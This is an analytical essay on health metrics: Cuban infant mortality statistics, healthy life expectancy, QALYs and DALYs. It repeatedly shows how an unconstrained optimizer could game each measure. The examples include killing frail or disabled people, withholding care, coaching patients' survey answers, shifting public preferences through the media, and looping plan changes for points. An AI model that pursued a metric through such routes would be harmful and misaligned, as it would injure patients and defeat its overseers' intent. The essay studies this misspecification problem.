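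The ratio of late fetal to early neonatal deaths can be used to correct the infant mortality rate. Suppose a country records 12 late fetal deaths and 2 early neonatal deaths per 1,000 births. If the total of 14 is right but the true ratio is 1.8, there should be 9 late fetal deaths and 5 early neonatal deaths, so the infant mortality rate is too low by 3 per 1,000. Gonzalez's corrections raised Cuba's infant mortality rate from 5.79 per 1,000 to between 7.45 and 11.16, and lowered male life expectancy by 0.22 to 0.55 years. The rule of thumb above would give a reduction of about 0.13 to 0.41 years, so the published range may be a little high.

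The ratio is only circumstantial evidence, because an unusual ratio can arise without deliberate misreporting. *Variation in classification of live birth with newborn period death* (Woods, Davis and colleagues, 2014) studied North Carolina, where doctors had no national target to meet. It found that the hospital helped to predict whether a death was classed as fetal or neonatal, even after adjusting for differences between mothers and infants. Late abortions could also inflate Cuba's ratio if its records count them as fetal deaths. *CCHD Screening Implementation Efforts in Latin American Countries* reports that more than 99% of pregnant women in Cuba have a scan of the fetal heart, and that many end the pregnancy if the scan shows a serious defect. Those abortions would lower infant mortality without any falsified records. McGuire and Frankel (2005), in *Mortality Decline in Cuba, 1900–1959*,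 call Cuba's statistics "among the most complete and accurate in the world".

A second accusation is that doctors pressure women with risky pregnancies to have abortions. Berdine and colleagues calculate that if 5% of Cuban abortions were of this kind, correcting for these and the relabelling would lower male life expectancy by 1.46 to 1.79 years. The 5% is an assumption. By the rule of thumb, the result also seems to require that nearly half of these pregnancies would otherwise have ended in an infant's death.

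The better evidence for coercion is ethnographic. In *Making sense of dictatorships and health outcomes*, Geloso, Berdine and Powell rely largely on interviews by the anthropologist Katherine Hirschfeld. They describe doctors who confine pregnant women in maternity homes against their will because a mother's behaviour might make the doctors miss a target. It is unclear how often this happens. Geloso and his colleagues also argue that a dictatorship can do very well on any single indicator it chooses by forcing resources towards it, and that Cuba does less well on maternal mortality and health-adjusted life expectancy than on infant mortality.

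*The virtues of repression* (2018), a published reply, argues that Cuba's indicators are excellent by world standards even after the proposed corrections, and that manipulation is not unique to Cuba or to authoritarian governments. Geloso and colleagues agree with the first point.

It is less clear whether the revolution's health policies are responsible. *Long-term health and human capital effects of massive investments in public health* (Mellace and Spruk, 2026) compares Cuba with a weighted mix of other countries in the Americas that had followed a similar path before 1961. It finds infant mortality 15–29% lower in Cuba, and a smaller gain in life expectancy that weakened after 1990. *The Cuban Revolution and Infant Mortality* (Bologna Pavlik and Geloso, 2018) uses the same technique and finds that infant mortality at first rose relative to the comparison group, then partly returned to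 trend. Gonzalez's smallest correction for relabelling raises Cuba's infant mortality rate by 29%. In any year to which it applied, that correction would cancel most or all of the reduction Mellace and Spruk estimate.

Cuba's official infant mortality rate has since risen from 4 per 1,000 in 2018 to 9.9 in 2025, according to Xinhua's *U.S. embargo inflicts severe humanitarian toll on Cuba* (2026), which reports the view that US sanctions are mainly to blame. The Rio Times' *Cuba’s Infant Deaths Jump to 9.9 per 1,000* (2026) mentions blackouts and shortages. If doctors were still relabelling deaths, they were not relabelling enough to hide a crisis. The old ratio is still hard to explain by chance, so some deaths were probably misclassified in earlier years, but nobody has shown how much of this was deliberate.

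### Healthy life expectancy

The usual way to calculate healthy life expectancy is the Sullivan method, named after the American statistician Daniel Sullivan. It multiplies the years lived in each age group of a life table by the share of people that age in good health, adds up the results and divides by the number of births. If the share in poor health in the US table is 5% below age 20, then 8%, 15%, 30% and 55% from age 80, the healthy years come to 6,595,000, or 66 of the 79 years per newborn.

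Sullivan's method combines this year's death rates with disabilities that built up over decades, so it responds slowly to changes in the number of new cases. Some demographers therefore prefer to move the imaginary cohort between health, illness and death at this year's rates of falling ill, recovering and dying. Murray and colleagues note that the two approaches may give similar results in real populations.

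A bigger problem is deciding how much a year in poor health should count. Many versions of healthy life expectancy classify people as either healthy or unhealthy and count only the healthy years. Murray and colleagues point out that this gives a year lived with a disability the same value as being dead. It also makes the result very sensitive to where statisticians draw the line between healthy and unhealthy.

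When years lived with disability have a weight of zero, healthy life expectancy gives an optimizer no reason to keep permanently disabled people alive. The measure multiplies the number of survivors at each age by the share who are healthy, which gives the number of healthy survivors. If disabled people die sooner, the number of survivors falls but the healthy share rises, and in a steady state the two changes cancel exactly.

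In a hypothetical population, healthy people die at a rate of 1% a year and become permanently disabled at the same rate. They leave good health at a combined rate of 2% a year, so they average 50 healthy years, and half become disabled before they die. The rows below differ only in the death rate of disabled people.

| Yearly death rate of disabled people | Healthy years | Disabled years | Life expectancy | Healthy share of life |
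|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 60 | 83% |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 55 | 91% |
| 50% | 50 | 1 | 51 | 98% |

An optimizer that maximized healthy years on a limited budget would stop paying for any care that kept disabled people alive without curing them. One that maximized the healthy share of life could raise that share by killing them. Giving disabled years a positive weight removes the indifference to whether disabled people survive. If a disabled year counts as half a healthy year, the measure falls from 55 to 50.5 between the first row and the last. The possibility of recovery would also help, because a disabled person who might recover could lose healthy years by dying.

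Governments set targets for healthy life expectancy. Britain's 2022 Levelling Up white paper aimed to raise it by five years by 2035, and the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised to halve the gap in it between England's richest and poorest regions. The official British figure counts the years in which people describe their health as good or very good, so it excludes years in "fair" health. Officials could raise the figure by persuading people to rate their health more highly, and they could narrow the regional gap by moving healthy people into poor regions.

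Japan's health plan for 2024 to 2035 aims for healthy life expectancy to rise by more than life expectancy. This is a sensible aim if the alternative is more years of illness at the end of life. But in the imaginary population, going from the first row to the second cuts life expectancy by five years and leaves healthy life expectancy unchanged, so even a tiny rise in healthy years would then meet the target. Japanese officials plainly don't intend this, but an optimizer given only the two numbers would have no information about their intent.

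### Removing the frail

Outside a steady state, an optimizer could go beyond neglect and kill people to raise life expectancy in later years. Suppose again that the sickest 5% at every age account for half of the deaths, this time in the United States, and that an optimizer kills all of them in a single year. At every age, the probability of dying that year rises to 5% plus half its usual level, and period life expectancy falls from 79 years to about 19. The next year, the surviving 95% have death rates little more than half the old ones, so life expectancy jumps to about 86. It then drifts back towards 79 as other people become frail. The loss of the 5% does not lower life expectancy after the first year, because life expectancy does not depend on how many people there are.

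Whether killing the frail would raise an optimizer's score depends on how the score is calculated. Life expectancy falls by 60 years in the year of the killing, and a later gain of 7 would have to last for nearly nine years to make that up, so an optimizer scored on the average of every year might well leave the frail alone. One scored only on the figure for a target year, such as 2035, would kill them in 2034. If it could send them abroad instead, it would avoid the drop in life expectancy and could do so under either rule.

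A measure that counted all the remaining years lived by everyone alive at the start, including people who later left, would remove most of the incentive. Every year taken from the frail would then lower the total, and a later fall in the death rate would not offset the loss. The optimizer could still raise the total if it took the money it saved on their care and used it to give other people more years than the frail had lost.

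## Quality-adjusted life years

Healthy life expectancy usually sorts people into healthy and unhealthy. A QALY calculation gives each state of health its own weight, so it can distinguish a sore knee from constant pain. Health agencies mostly get the weights by combining a questionnaire for patients with a survey of the general public.

### How researchers put a number on a state of health

The best-known questionnaire, EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, EQ-5D-5L, patients choose one of five levels for each, from no problems to extreme problems. Their answers form a five-digit profile, as ISPOR's *How Is Health Valued in the United Kingdom?* (2026) explains. Full health is 11111, the worst state is 55555, and there are 3,125 possible profiles. The digits are only labels, so 21111 may be better or worse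 than 11112.

Members of the public then supply the weights, usually through the time trade-off method. An interviewer describes a state and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in that state. Someone who answers 7.5 years gives the state a weight of 0.75.

Some people would rather die at once than live in the state, so the interviewer needs a different question for them. *The QALY is ableist* (Schneider, 2021) gives the example of a person who is indifferent between 5 years in full health and 10 years in full health followed by 10 years in the state. The second option adds 5 healthy years and 10 years in the state. These must cancel out for the person to be indifferent, so the state's weight is −0.5.

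Because no survey can cover every health state, Rowen, Mukuria, Nathan and their co-authors produced the new UK weights by interviewing 1,200 adults about 102 states and using a statistical model to fill in the rest (*A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, 2026). A table of such weights is called a value set. The older UK value set, from interviews in the early 1990s, covers a three-level version of the questionnaire and is simple enough to use by hand. Each state's weight starts at 1. Having any problem lowers it by 0.081, moderate pain by another 0.123 and moderate anxiety by another 0.071, so someone with both has a weight of 0.725. Four years in that state come to 2.9 QALYs, and a complete cure lasting four years adds 1.1.

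### What the arithmetic assumes

Multiplying a quality weight by time assumes that a year in a given state has the same value regardless of how long the state has lasted or what came before it. Ten years at a weight of 0.5 count the same as five years at 1, so an optimizer could swap one for the other regardless of the patient's preference. Maximizing expected QALYs also does not account for attitudes to risk, since a certain five years in full health scores the same as a coin toss between ten such years and immediate death. USC Schaeffer Center's *How to Advance the Debate over QALYs* reports that very sick people tend to favour the riskier option.

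Adding QALYs across people implies that enough small gains outweigh any large one. If a cream raises a person's quality weight by 0.01 for a year, giving it to 4,001 people produces more QALYs than saving the life of someone with 40 healthy years ahead.

The standard calculation also counts a QALY the same whoever gains it, although NICE now gives extra weight to some severe illnesses. This is fair in one sense, because a rich patient's QALYs count no more than a poor one's. But it also means that a larger gain to other people makes up for one person's loss. Suppose a surgeon kills a healthy person with 40 years left and uses the organs to give five patients ten years each at a weight of 0.9. The total rises by 5 QALYs. No health service would consider this option, but an optimizer whose only objective is the total would have no reason to exclude it.

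### Oregon's first list

In 1989 Oregon decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to more people and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. A state commission estimated the cost and benefit of more than 1,600 pairs of conditions and treatments, using quality weights from a telephone survey of residents. Its first draft list, in May 1990, ranked these pairs by cost per unit of quality-adjusted life.

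The draft ranked capping a tooth just ahead of surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman if untreated. It also ranked splints for jaw pain ahead of removing an inflamed appendix. A capped tooth cost about $38 and gained 0.08 QALYs a year for four years, or about a third of a QALY. The pregnancy surgery cost about $4,000 and gained 0.71 QALYs a year for 48 years, or about 34 QALYs. Both therefore cost about $118 per QALY. By the commission's figures, capping 105 teeth produced about as much benefit as one pregnancy surgery, for about the same cost.

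Crude estimates of cost and duration explain some of the odd rankings. Better data would have moved many items, but the ranking would still have relied on the assumption that small gains add up. The commission dropped the draft, grouped treatments into broad categories, put many life-saving ones near the top, and moved individual items by hand.

The federal government still refused permission in 1992. The health secretary, Louis Sullivan, objected that the plan valued a disabled person's life less than other people's, contrary to the Americans with Disabilities Act. Oregon removed the survey's quality weights and won approval the following year.

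### NICE's threshold

NICE uses cost per QALY as a guide, and its committees can consider other evidence. Its standard threshold was £20,000–£30,000 per QALY for many years. On 1 December 2025 it announced an increase to £25,000–£35,000, as The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* (2025) reported. NICE already recommended 91% of the treatments it evaluated, around 70 a year, and expects the change to add three to five. For treatments of very rare diseases, it accepts £100,000–£300,000 per QALY.

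These thresholds appear higher than a strict QALY maximizer would set. Health economists estimate that existing NHS services produce an extra QALY for about £13,000. If so, spending £30,000 on a drug that adds one QALY displaces care that would have added about 2.3.

NICE also confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would replace the weights from the 1990s with the new UK value set, according to *NICE has updated how it values quality of life* (Lamb, 2026), published by the drug industry's trade association. NICE's April consultation document, *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), says the change will apply to new evaluations and that NICE will not reopen old decisions because of it.

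### Limits in American law

In the United States, by contrast, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, but negotiators may not use research in a way that gives less value to extending the life of someone who is elderly, disabled or terminally ill. A letter signed by the kidney patients' association AAKP quotes this rule.

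In 2024 the health department updated its rules under Section 504, the law against disability discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. The update covers "value assessment methods", according to National Health Law Program's *HHS Finalizes Rule to Strengthen Protections for People with Disabilities*. It forbids those bodies from denying care based on a measure that values life extension less because of disability. Several states sued over the rules. On 23 September 2026 a judge struck down the parts about serving disabled people in the community, but the rest of the update still stands, according to the disability-rights group DREDF. The judge dismissed the states' other claims without prejudice, so the states can sue again.

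Some members of Congress want to ban QALYs completely from federal health programmes. A bill to do this passed the House of Representatives along party lines in February 2024, as Pink Sheet's *QALY Bill Clears House* reported, but never became law. A successor, H.R. 3864, went to committee on 10 June 2025, and Congress Docket's *Protecting Health Care for All Patients Act of 2025* (2025) showed no further action a year later.

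The 2022 and 2024 provisions are narrower. They concern the value of extending a disabled person's life, and analysts can still count improvements in quality of life.

### The disability objection

The objection behind these laws runs as follows:

1. A QALY maximizer gives priority to whoever gains the most QALYs for the money.
2. A year lived with a disability has a weight below 1.
3. So saving a disabled person gains fewer QALYs than saving someone else for the same number of years.
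4. It is wrong to put a person further back in the queue for life-saving care because of a disability.
5. So it is wrong to allocate life-saving care by maximizing QALYs.

The philosopher John Harris called this "double jeopardy" in 1987. *Refined utilitarianism in practice* describes the idea as disabled people first having a lower quality of life and then getting lower priority for treatment because of it.

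Peter Singer and three colleagues replied in 1995 with a veil-of-ignorance argument. Suppose only one of two people can have a life-saving operation that would give either of them ten more years. One would live at a weight of 1 and the other at 0.6. If you had an equal chance of being either person, saving the first would give you 5 expected QALYs and saving the second only 3. A self-interested chooser would therefore prefer the QALY rule, which is a reason to reject the fourth premise. Harris did not accept this, holding that everyone who wants to go on living has an equal claim because each stands to lose everything he or she has.

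Singer's reply explains why someone might agree to the rule in advance, but it gives the disabled patient little reason to accept the result, particularly if she values her life as much as anyone else values theirs.

Another reply is to question the second premise. People who have a condition usually rate life with it more highly than people who only imagine it. Schneider describes a Swedish study in which about 45,000 people valued their own current health, and even the worst state received 0.34, compared with −0.594 in the older UK value set. Asking patients would therefore narrow but not close the gap between disabled and non-disabled lives.

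Disabled people may not lose out overall. Ma, Neumann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Quality-Adjusted-Life-Year-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses Discriminate Against Disabled Patients?*, looked at 11 published analyses and found that the disabled group gained more QALYs or had better cost-effectiveness in nine. This is useful evidence against a general bias, though the sample is small. It doesn't resolve Harris's complaint, which concerns treatments that extend life without improving it.

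### Equal lives or valuable cures

Suppose a year with paralysis has weight v and a year in full health has weight 1. Extending a paralysed person's life by ten years is then worth 10v, and curing the paralysis of someone with ten years left to live is worth 10(1 − v). The two values add up to 10, so changing v to raise one lowers the other.

| Weight of a year with paralysis | Saving a paralysed person for ten years | Curing a paralysed person for ten years |
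|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 |

Saving the life of someone who then lives ten years in full health is worth 10 QALYs, so the two lives count equally only in the last row. In that row, curing paralysis is worth nothing, and an optimizer would spend nothing on it.

If saving someone who will live with paralysis is worth as much as saving someone who will live without it, then life with paralysis must have the same score as life without it. The value of a cure is the difference between those scores, so it is zero. A better survey could not solve this problem, because it follows from how the values are calculated. Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord compare such problems to bubbles under wallpaper, which come up somewhere else when pressed flat.

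The United States has had a similar dispute. In a 2019 report, the National Council on Disability, a federal advisory body, argued that QALYs discriminate against people with disabilities. ICER, a non-profit institute that assesses the value of drugs, replied that leaving out quality of life would mean ignoring what patients experience. Most people want a health measure to value disabled people's lives equally and also to count improvements in quality of life, but no single weight for a health state can do both.

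NICE's change of weights shows the trade-off in real decisions. Researchers recalculated 39 past decisions with the new value set, which gave higher total QALYs both with and without the new treatment in every appraisal. NICE reports the median changes:

| Type of medicine | Change in cost per QALY |
|---|---|
| Cancer medicines | −12% |
| Other medicines that extend life | −9% |
| Other medicines that do not extend life | +59% |

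The last group includes treatments for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis. A 59% rise in cost per QALY means the estimated gain fell by about 37%, although the drugs worked as well as before. Years of illness now count for more, so treatments gain more QALYs by extending those years and fewer by relieving the illness. NICE acknowledges that people with some chronic and disabling conditions could lose access to treatments as a result.

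### Equal value of life years gained

ICER also uses a measure intended to avoid the dilemma, called equal value of life years gained. It assigns a weight of 0.851, the average for the US population, to every year that a treatment adds to anyone's life. Improvements in quality of life during years the patient would have lived anyway count as they do in an ordinary QALY calculation.

On this measure, saving a paralysed person for ten years is worth 8.51, the same as saving anyone else. With v at 0.6, curing someone who would have lived those ten years anyway is worth 4. Lives count equally and the cure still has value, so the measure seems to meet both requirements, which no choice of v did.

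A drug that saves a paralysed patient and also cures the paralysis scores 8.51, the same as a drug that saves her and leaves her paralysed. Partnership to Improve Patient Care, an advocacy group that opposes QALYs, lists this among the measure's weaknesses. If one drug saves her and a second then cures the paralysis, the first scores 8.51 and the second scores 4, because she is already going to live. The total is 12.51, although she ends up in the same position as with the single drug that does both.

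An optimizer could exploit this without treating anyone. Suppose a patient will die without help, and the optimizer gets points for each change to its plans. It plans to save her (+8.51), adds a cure (+4), then cancels both. If lost years count at the same flat rate as added ones, cancelling loses 8.51 points. The patient's prospects are unchanged, but the optimizer has gained 4 points and can repeat the cycle. Comparing every plan with one fixed baseline prevents this, but then a cure again adds no points if the same plan also saves the patient's life.

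Human analysts are unlikely to fall into the cycle, since they compare a few treatments at a time and ICER reports both kinds of result in every assessment. The measure is useful as a second opinion, but an optimizer with it as an objective either could fall into the cycle or would ignore some cures.

### Weights below zero

The older UK value set gives 84 of its 243 states a weight below zero. The lowest weight, −0.594, is for extreme problems on all five questions. Ten years in that state come to −5.94 QALYs, so ending the life of someone who would otherwise live those ten years counts as a gain of 5.94 QALYs. The new value set has a similar minimum of −0.567, according to ISPOR's *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L*.

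The same weight makes curing the person very valuable. Ten years in full health would be worth 10 QALYs, so a cure gains 15.94. An optimizer with effective medicine and ample money would cure everyone in this state. With a limited budget, it would compare gains per pound and prefer killing a patient if a cure cost more than about 2.7 times as much as killing. Killing costs little, and it also frees the money that would have paid for the patient's care.

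These weights can differ greatly from patients' own views. Bernfort, Gerdle and colleagues (2018), in *People in states worse than dead*, surveyed Swedes aged 65 and over and found 115 respondents, or 1.8%, in states with values below zero in the older UK value set. About 45% of the 115 said they were happy or fairly happy. Many of the others were clearly unhappy, but that does not mean they would rather be dead.

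The size of a negative weight also depends on statisticians' choices. In the 1990s survey, raw answers could range from −39 to 1. The researchers rescaled the negative answers so that none fell below −1, a limit that Schneider calls rather arbitrary. *Valuing health-related quality of life* later reported a minimum of −0.285 from a survey for England, with only 5.1% of states below zero. NICE rejected that value set because of concerns about its data and modelling. The share of states below zero ranges from 2% in Zimbabwe to 60% in Singapore.

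Committees never recommend killing patients to gain QALYs. Killing is a crime, no company submits it for appraisal, and patients can refuse a treatment if they do not want to live longer. Schneider adds that agencies would surely see the problem with calculating QALYs for a mechanical ventilator that keeps alive someone with advanced motor neurone disease. An optimizer that had only the QALY total would lack these safeguards, because none of them is part of the total.

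Negative weights may still affect ordinary decisions, because an average can hide them. Schneider imagines a drug that would give three patients, with weights of −0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, ten more years each at the same weight, for £38,000 per patient. For the second and third patients alone, the cost is £12,667 per QALY. Including the first raises it to £22,800, above the example's £20,000 threshold. All three could then lose the drug because one patient's survival counts as a loss. In a 2019 NICE appraisal of nusinersen, a drug for spinal muscular atrophy, one group of patients had negative weights in four of the model's seven living states, so longer survival in those states lowered the drug's estimated benefit.

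Schneider argues that health agencies should stop using negative weights, so that extending a life never scores below zero, but does not prescribe a replacement. Setting all negative weights in the value set to zero would remove the direct gain from killing, but a year weighted at zero would still give an optimizer no reason to pay for someone's care. Easing someone's agony from −0.594 to −0.1 would also score nothing. Schneider accepts that negative weights can favour treatments that improve quality of life, but does not think this justifies the disadvantage they cause other patients. An agency could instead apply the limit only to added survival, which would still give credit for relief but would bring back the cycle of plans. Saving someone in the worst state scores 0, the cure scores 15.94, and cancelling both subtracts 10, so each round gains 5.94.

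### Pressure on the measurements

An optimizer can also raise QALYs by changing what patients say. In the older UK value set, extreme pain with no other problem has a weight of 0.264, while moderate pain has a weight of 0.796. Persuading a patient to tick "moderate" instead of "extreme" therefore adds 0.532 QALYs a year without easing any pain. Doing this with two patients for a year would add more QALYs than giving one person an extra year of healthy life. Staff could do it without lying, by asking the question just after giving a painkiller or by reminding patients how much worse others have it.

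Another way is to choose the questionnaire. Some studies use questions about one disease, or written descriptions of a typical patient, when EQ-5D misses important symptoms. That can be good practice, but it gives more options to an analyst who wants a particular answer. Requiring one standard questionnaire, as NICE generally does for adults, removes most of those options, but the results then leave out whatever that questionnaire omits. A QALY maximizer would have less reason to keep people sedated than an optimizer that minimizes deaths, because a sedated person cannot walk, wash or work. But EQ-5D has no question about freedom or friendship, so locking people up would lower their scores only if it affected their usual activities, made them anxious or harmed their health in some other way.

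The most powerful method is to change the preferences behind the weights. *Euthanasia, religiosity and the valuation of health states*, a study of an Irish survey, argues that people's beliefs about being dead and their attitudes to ending life matter for how they value health states. An optimizer with influence over the media could try to change those beliefs before the next survey. If its objective were the population's total QALYs, it would benefit from persuading the public that illness is easy to live with. If it were credited only for the QALYs its treatments added, it would benefit from making the public dread the diseases it could cure.

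An optimizer could also manipulate weights that come from patients themselves. People often adapt to illness by finding new things to enjoy, which is a real improvement in their lives. They may also come to expect less, and an optimizer could encourage that because it costs less than treatment. Fixing the weights before the optimizer starts would remove the incentive to change the public's preferences, but not the incentive to coach patients. Fixed weights also go out of date. NICE replaced its old weights partly because they reflected preferences from thirty years earlier.

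## Disability-adjusted life years

A QALY total is something to raise, while a DALY total is a gap to close. The gap has two parts:

DALY = YLL + YLD

Years of life lost (YLL) measure early death. Each death adds the remaining life expectancy at that age, taken from a reference life table. Years lived with disability (YLD) measure illness and injury. Each year in poor health adds a disability weight between 0 and 1. "Disability" here means any departure from full health, including migraine and depression.

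Suppose a woman goes blind at 40 and dies at 62. In the WHO reference table reproduced in *Reflection on modern methods* (Martinez, Soliz and colleagues, 2019), a death between ages 60 and 64 counts as 30.25 years of life lost. The 2010 round of the Global Burden of Disease study, the international project behind the DALY, gave blindness a weight of 0.195. Her 22 years of blindness add 22 × 0.195, or about 4.3, so her total is about 34.5 DALYs.

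### An ideal life for everybody

The standard reference table is the same for every country, so a death at 30 counts equally in Chad and in Japan. The table depends on a judgment about how long people could live, and the two main producers of DALY figures have judged this differently. The Global Burden of Disease study uses the lowest death rate at each age in any country with more than 5 million people, so its table can combine one country's infant survival with another's survival in old age. *Changes in health in England, with analysis by English regions* used a version that gives a newborn a life expectancy of 86.02 years. WHO instead used the highest national life expectancy projected for 2050 because, as Martinez and colleagues explain, some deaths are preventable even where death rates are lowest. WHO's table gives a newborn 91.9 years, according to *Global, regional, and national disability-adjusted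 life-years (DALYs) for 315 diseases and injuries* (Kassebaum, Arora and colleagues, 2016).

To calculate YLD, researchers multiply the estimated number of people with each condition by its weight. When someone has several conditions, adding the weights could give a loss of more than one healthy year per year lived, so the study instead multiplies the fractions of full health that each condition leaves. Conditions with weights of 0.3 and 0.2 leave 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of a healthy year, a loss of 0.44.

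The newest round, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025), estimates that the world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, or about a third of a year per person. Non-communicable diseases account for 1.80 billion of these. Infections, maternal and newborn conditions, and malnutrition account for 681 million, and injuries account for the rest. The largest non-communicable cause is heart disease from narrowed arteries, at 193 million, followed by stroke, at 157 million.

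Total DALYs rose by 6.1% between 2010 and 2023 because the population grew and aged, while the age-standardized rate fell by 12.6%. An optimizer that had to reduce the total would get no credit for lowering the rate unless the rate fell fast enough to outweigh that growth and ageing.

### How surveys set the disability weights

Small panels of health professionals set the weights in the 1990s by answering two kinds of question. For blindness, they first judged how many blind people would need to gain a year of life to match a one-year gain for 1,000 healthy people. They then judged how many blind people would need to regain their sight for a year to match that same gain. A weight of 0.6 corresponds to answers of 2,500 and about 1,667, because 2,500 × 0.4 = 1,000 and 1,667 × 0.6 ≈ 1,000.

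Panel members' two answers often implied different weights, and the organizers asked them to revise their answers until the weights agreed. Arnesen and Nord (1999) objected to this in *The value of DALY life*. Someone who thinks a blind person's life is worth as much as anyone else's will answer 1,000 to the first question. That answer implies a weight of 0 for blindness, so no number of cures can be enough to answer the second question. To give cures any value, she has to change her first answer and value blind people's lives less, a dilemma that QALYs also face.

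The 2010 round replaced the panels with surveys of the public. Salomon and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, collected answers from about 30,000 people through household surveys in five countries and an online survey. Each question described two imaginary people in a sentence or two each and asked which was healthier. A statistical model then placed every health state on a line, putting two states closer together the more evenly people split between them.

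That ranks the conditions and shows how far apart they are, but it doesn't set the zero and one of the scale. To set them, the online survey also had respondents compare a programme that prevents 1,000 rapid deaths with one that prevents a larger number of lifelong, non-fatal cases of a condition. If people consider preventing 5,000 cases as good as preventing the 1,000 deaths, the condition's weight is 0.2. Turner and colleagues note that the same DALY weights apply everywhere, whereas QALY weights usually come from each country's own population.

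The change of method altered some weights substantially. Blindness fell from 0.594 to 0.195, probably in part because many people consider a blind person healthy. As a result, curing someone who would otherwise be blind for 40 years averted about 8 DALYs instead of about 24. The wording of a condition's description also affects its weight. Complete hearing loss had a weight of 0.033 in the 2010 round. For the next round, researchers rewrote the description to cover difficulties in communicating, and *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study* (Salomon et al., 2015) reported a weight of 0.215, more than six times as high for the same hearing loss.

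### Age-weighting and discounting

DALYs in the 1990s also depended on the age at which people lost their healthy years. A year lived at age x counted as

0.1658 × x × e^(−0.04x)

years. This comes to 0 at birth, 0.68 at age 5, a peak of 1.52 at 25, 0.90 at 60 and 0.54 at 80. Researchers also discounted future years at 3%. With both adjustments, a newborn's death cost about 33 DALYs and the death of someone aged between 5 and 20 cost about 36.

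Anand and Hanson (1997), in *Disability-adjusted life years: a critical review*, argued that the designers had confused measuring a burden with deciding whom to help. In their view, a month of severe pain is as bad at 70 as at 25, and as bad next year as now. If young adults should be treated first because other people depend on them, that reason belongs in the decision about spending. They also thought the measure should have counted poverty and lack of help, which make the same illness a heavier burden.

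In *Understanding DALYs*, Murray and Acharya (1997) replied that age weights are justified because children and old people depend on the adults in between, and because everyone who lives a full life passes through every age. Favouring 25-year-olds over 70-year-olds therefore treats whole lives alike, while favouring the rich would not. Murray also wanted to leave income out of the measure so that the death of a 40-year-old would count the same in a slum and a wealthy suburb.

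The reply about age works only for people who reach old age. A child who dies at 4 has lived only through years with a low weight.

Murray's main argument for discounting concerned research and disease eradication. Without discounting, a programme that averts one DALY a year forever averts an infinite number, so it would deserve the whole health budget however small its yearly benefit. At a 3% discount rate, the total is about 33. An optimizer maximizing the undiscounted total with no time limit would spend everything on such a programme, which no ministry would do, so the argument is stronger for machines than for the committees it was written for. However, a small allowance for the risk that the benefits stop would also make the total finite.

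By 2000, Murray and colleagues described age weights as a feature of some variants of the DALY. The 2010 Global Burden of Disease study dropped both age weighting and discounting after consulting philosophers, ethicists and economists. In WHO's current table, a newborn's death counts as 91.9 years lost and a death in the early twenties as about 70. An optimizer choosing between saving a newborn and a 20-year-old for the same money would have picked the 20-year-old under the old rules but would pick the newborn under the new ones.

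### Why the ideal has to stay fixed

Some early health gap measures used local life expectancy instead of a common reference. Someone who died at 30 lost however many more years a 30-year-old in that country could expect to live. This method can make a population look worse when its death rates fall at every age. Murray and colleagues show this with two imaginary populations whose members die at an even pace.

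If the last member dies at age M, the share still alive at age x is 1 − x/M, and life expectancy at birth is M/2. A person alive at x can expect another (M − x)/2 years. Since deaths are spread evenly between 0 and M, the average of these losses is M/4. Raising M from 50 to 75 gives:

| | Last death at 50 | Last death at 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 25 | 37.5 |
| Yearly death rate at age 25 | 4% | 2% |
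| Average loss against local life expectancy | 12.5 | 18.75 |
| Average loss against an ideal age of 80 | 55 | 42.5 |

The second population has a lower death rate at every age, and its people live 50% longer on average. Its average years of life lost are also 50% higher when measured against local life expectancy. When loss is measured against a fixed age of 80, the average is 12.5 years lower, which is exactly the gain in average lifespan.

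The same holds for any fixed table in which the years left fall with age. Write L(x) for the reference years left at age x, and w(x) for the rate at which L falls at that age. Then

average loss = L(0) − ∫ (share alive at x) × w(x) dx

If L is fixed, lower death rates raise the share alive, so the integral grows and the average loss shrinks. But if L is derived from the population itself, L(0) grows too. In the example, L(0) grows by 12.5 years and the integral by only 6.25, so the average loss rises by 6.25 years.

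An optimizer that minimized this local version would have an incentive to shorten lives, because the recorded loss approaches zero as M does. The best possible result under this measure is that everyone dies at birth.

Some studies still use local life tables. *Dutch DALYs, current and future burden of disease in the Netherlands* uses current Dutch death rates because its figures inform Dutch policy and should reflect what that policy could gain. A local table works for comparing diseases within a single year, because every death is measured against the same one. Comparisons between years become unreliable when an agency updates the table.

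Global tables also change. Campbell (2025), in *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions*, gives 86.6 years as the ideal in the study's 2015 round, up from 86.02 in the previous one. The 2019 round used the lowest death rates observed in 2016, according to *Disability-adjusted life years associated with chronic comorbidities*. When the healthiest countries improve, the next table can assign a larger loss to every death. A country with the lowest death rates at every age is in effect measured against its own life table.

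This does no harm within one round, because researchers recalculate the whole series back to 1990. But an optimizer scored each year against that year's newest table could gain by holding back the healthiest countries. It could also remove them from the standard. Moving 600,000 people out of a country of 5.5 million would take the country below the population threshold, so its low death rates would no longer count.

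### What an extra year is worth in old age

Even with a fixed table, a year of life does not always save a whole YLL. Postponing a death by a year saves the difference between the reference years left at the two ages, which is w(x) in the formula above. The WHO figures in Martinez and colleagues' worked example show how it changes:

| Age at death moves from | to | Reference years left fall from | to | YLL saved per extra year lived |
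|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 10–14 | 84.52 | 79.53 | 1.00 |
| 40–44 | 45–49 | 49.73 | 44.81 | 0.98 |
| 60–64 | 65–69 | 30.25 | 25.49 | 0.95 |
| 75–79 | 80–84 | 16.43 | 12.51 | 0.78 |
| 86 | 106 | 7.60 | 7.60 | 0 |

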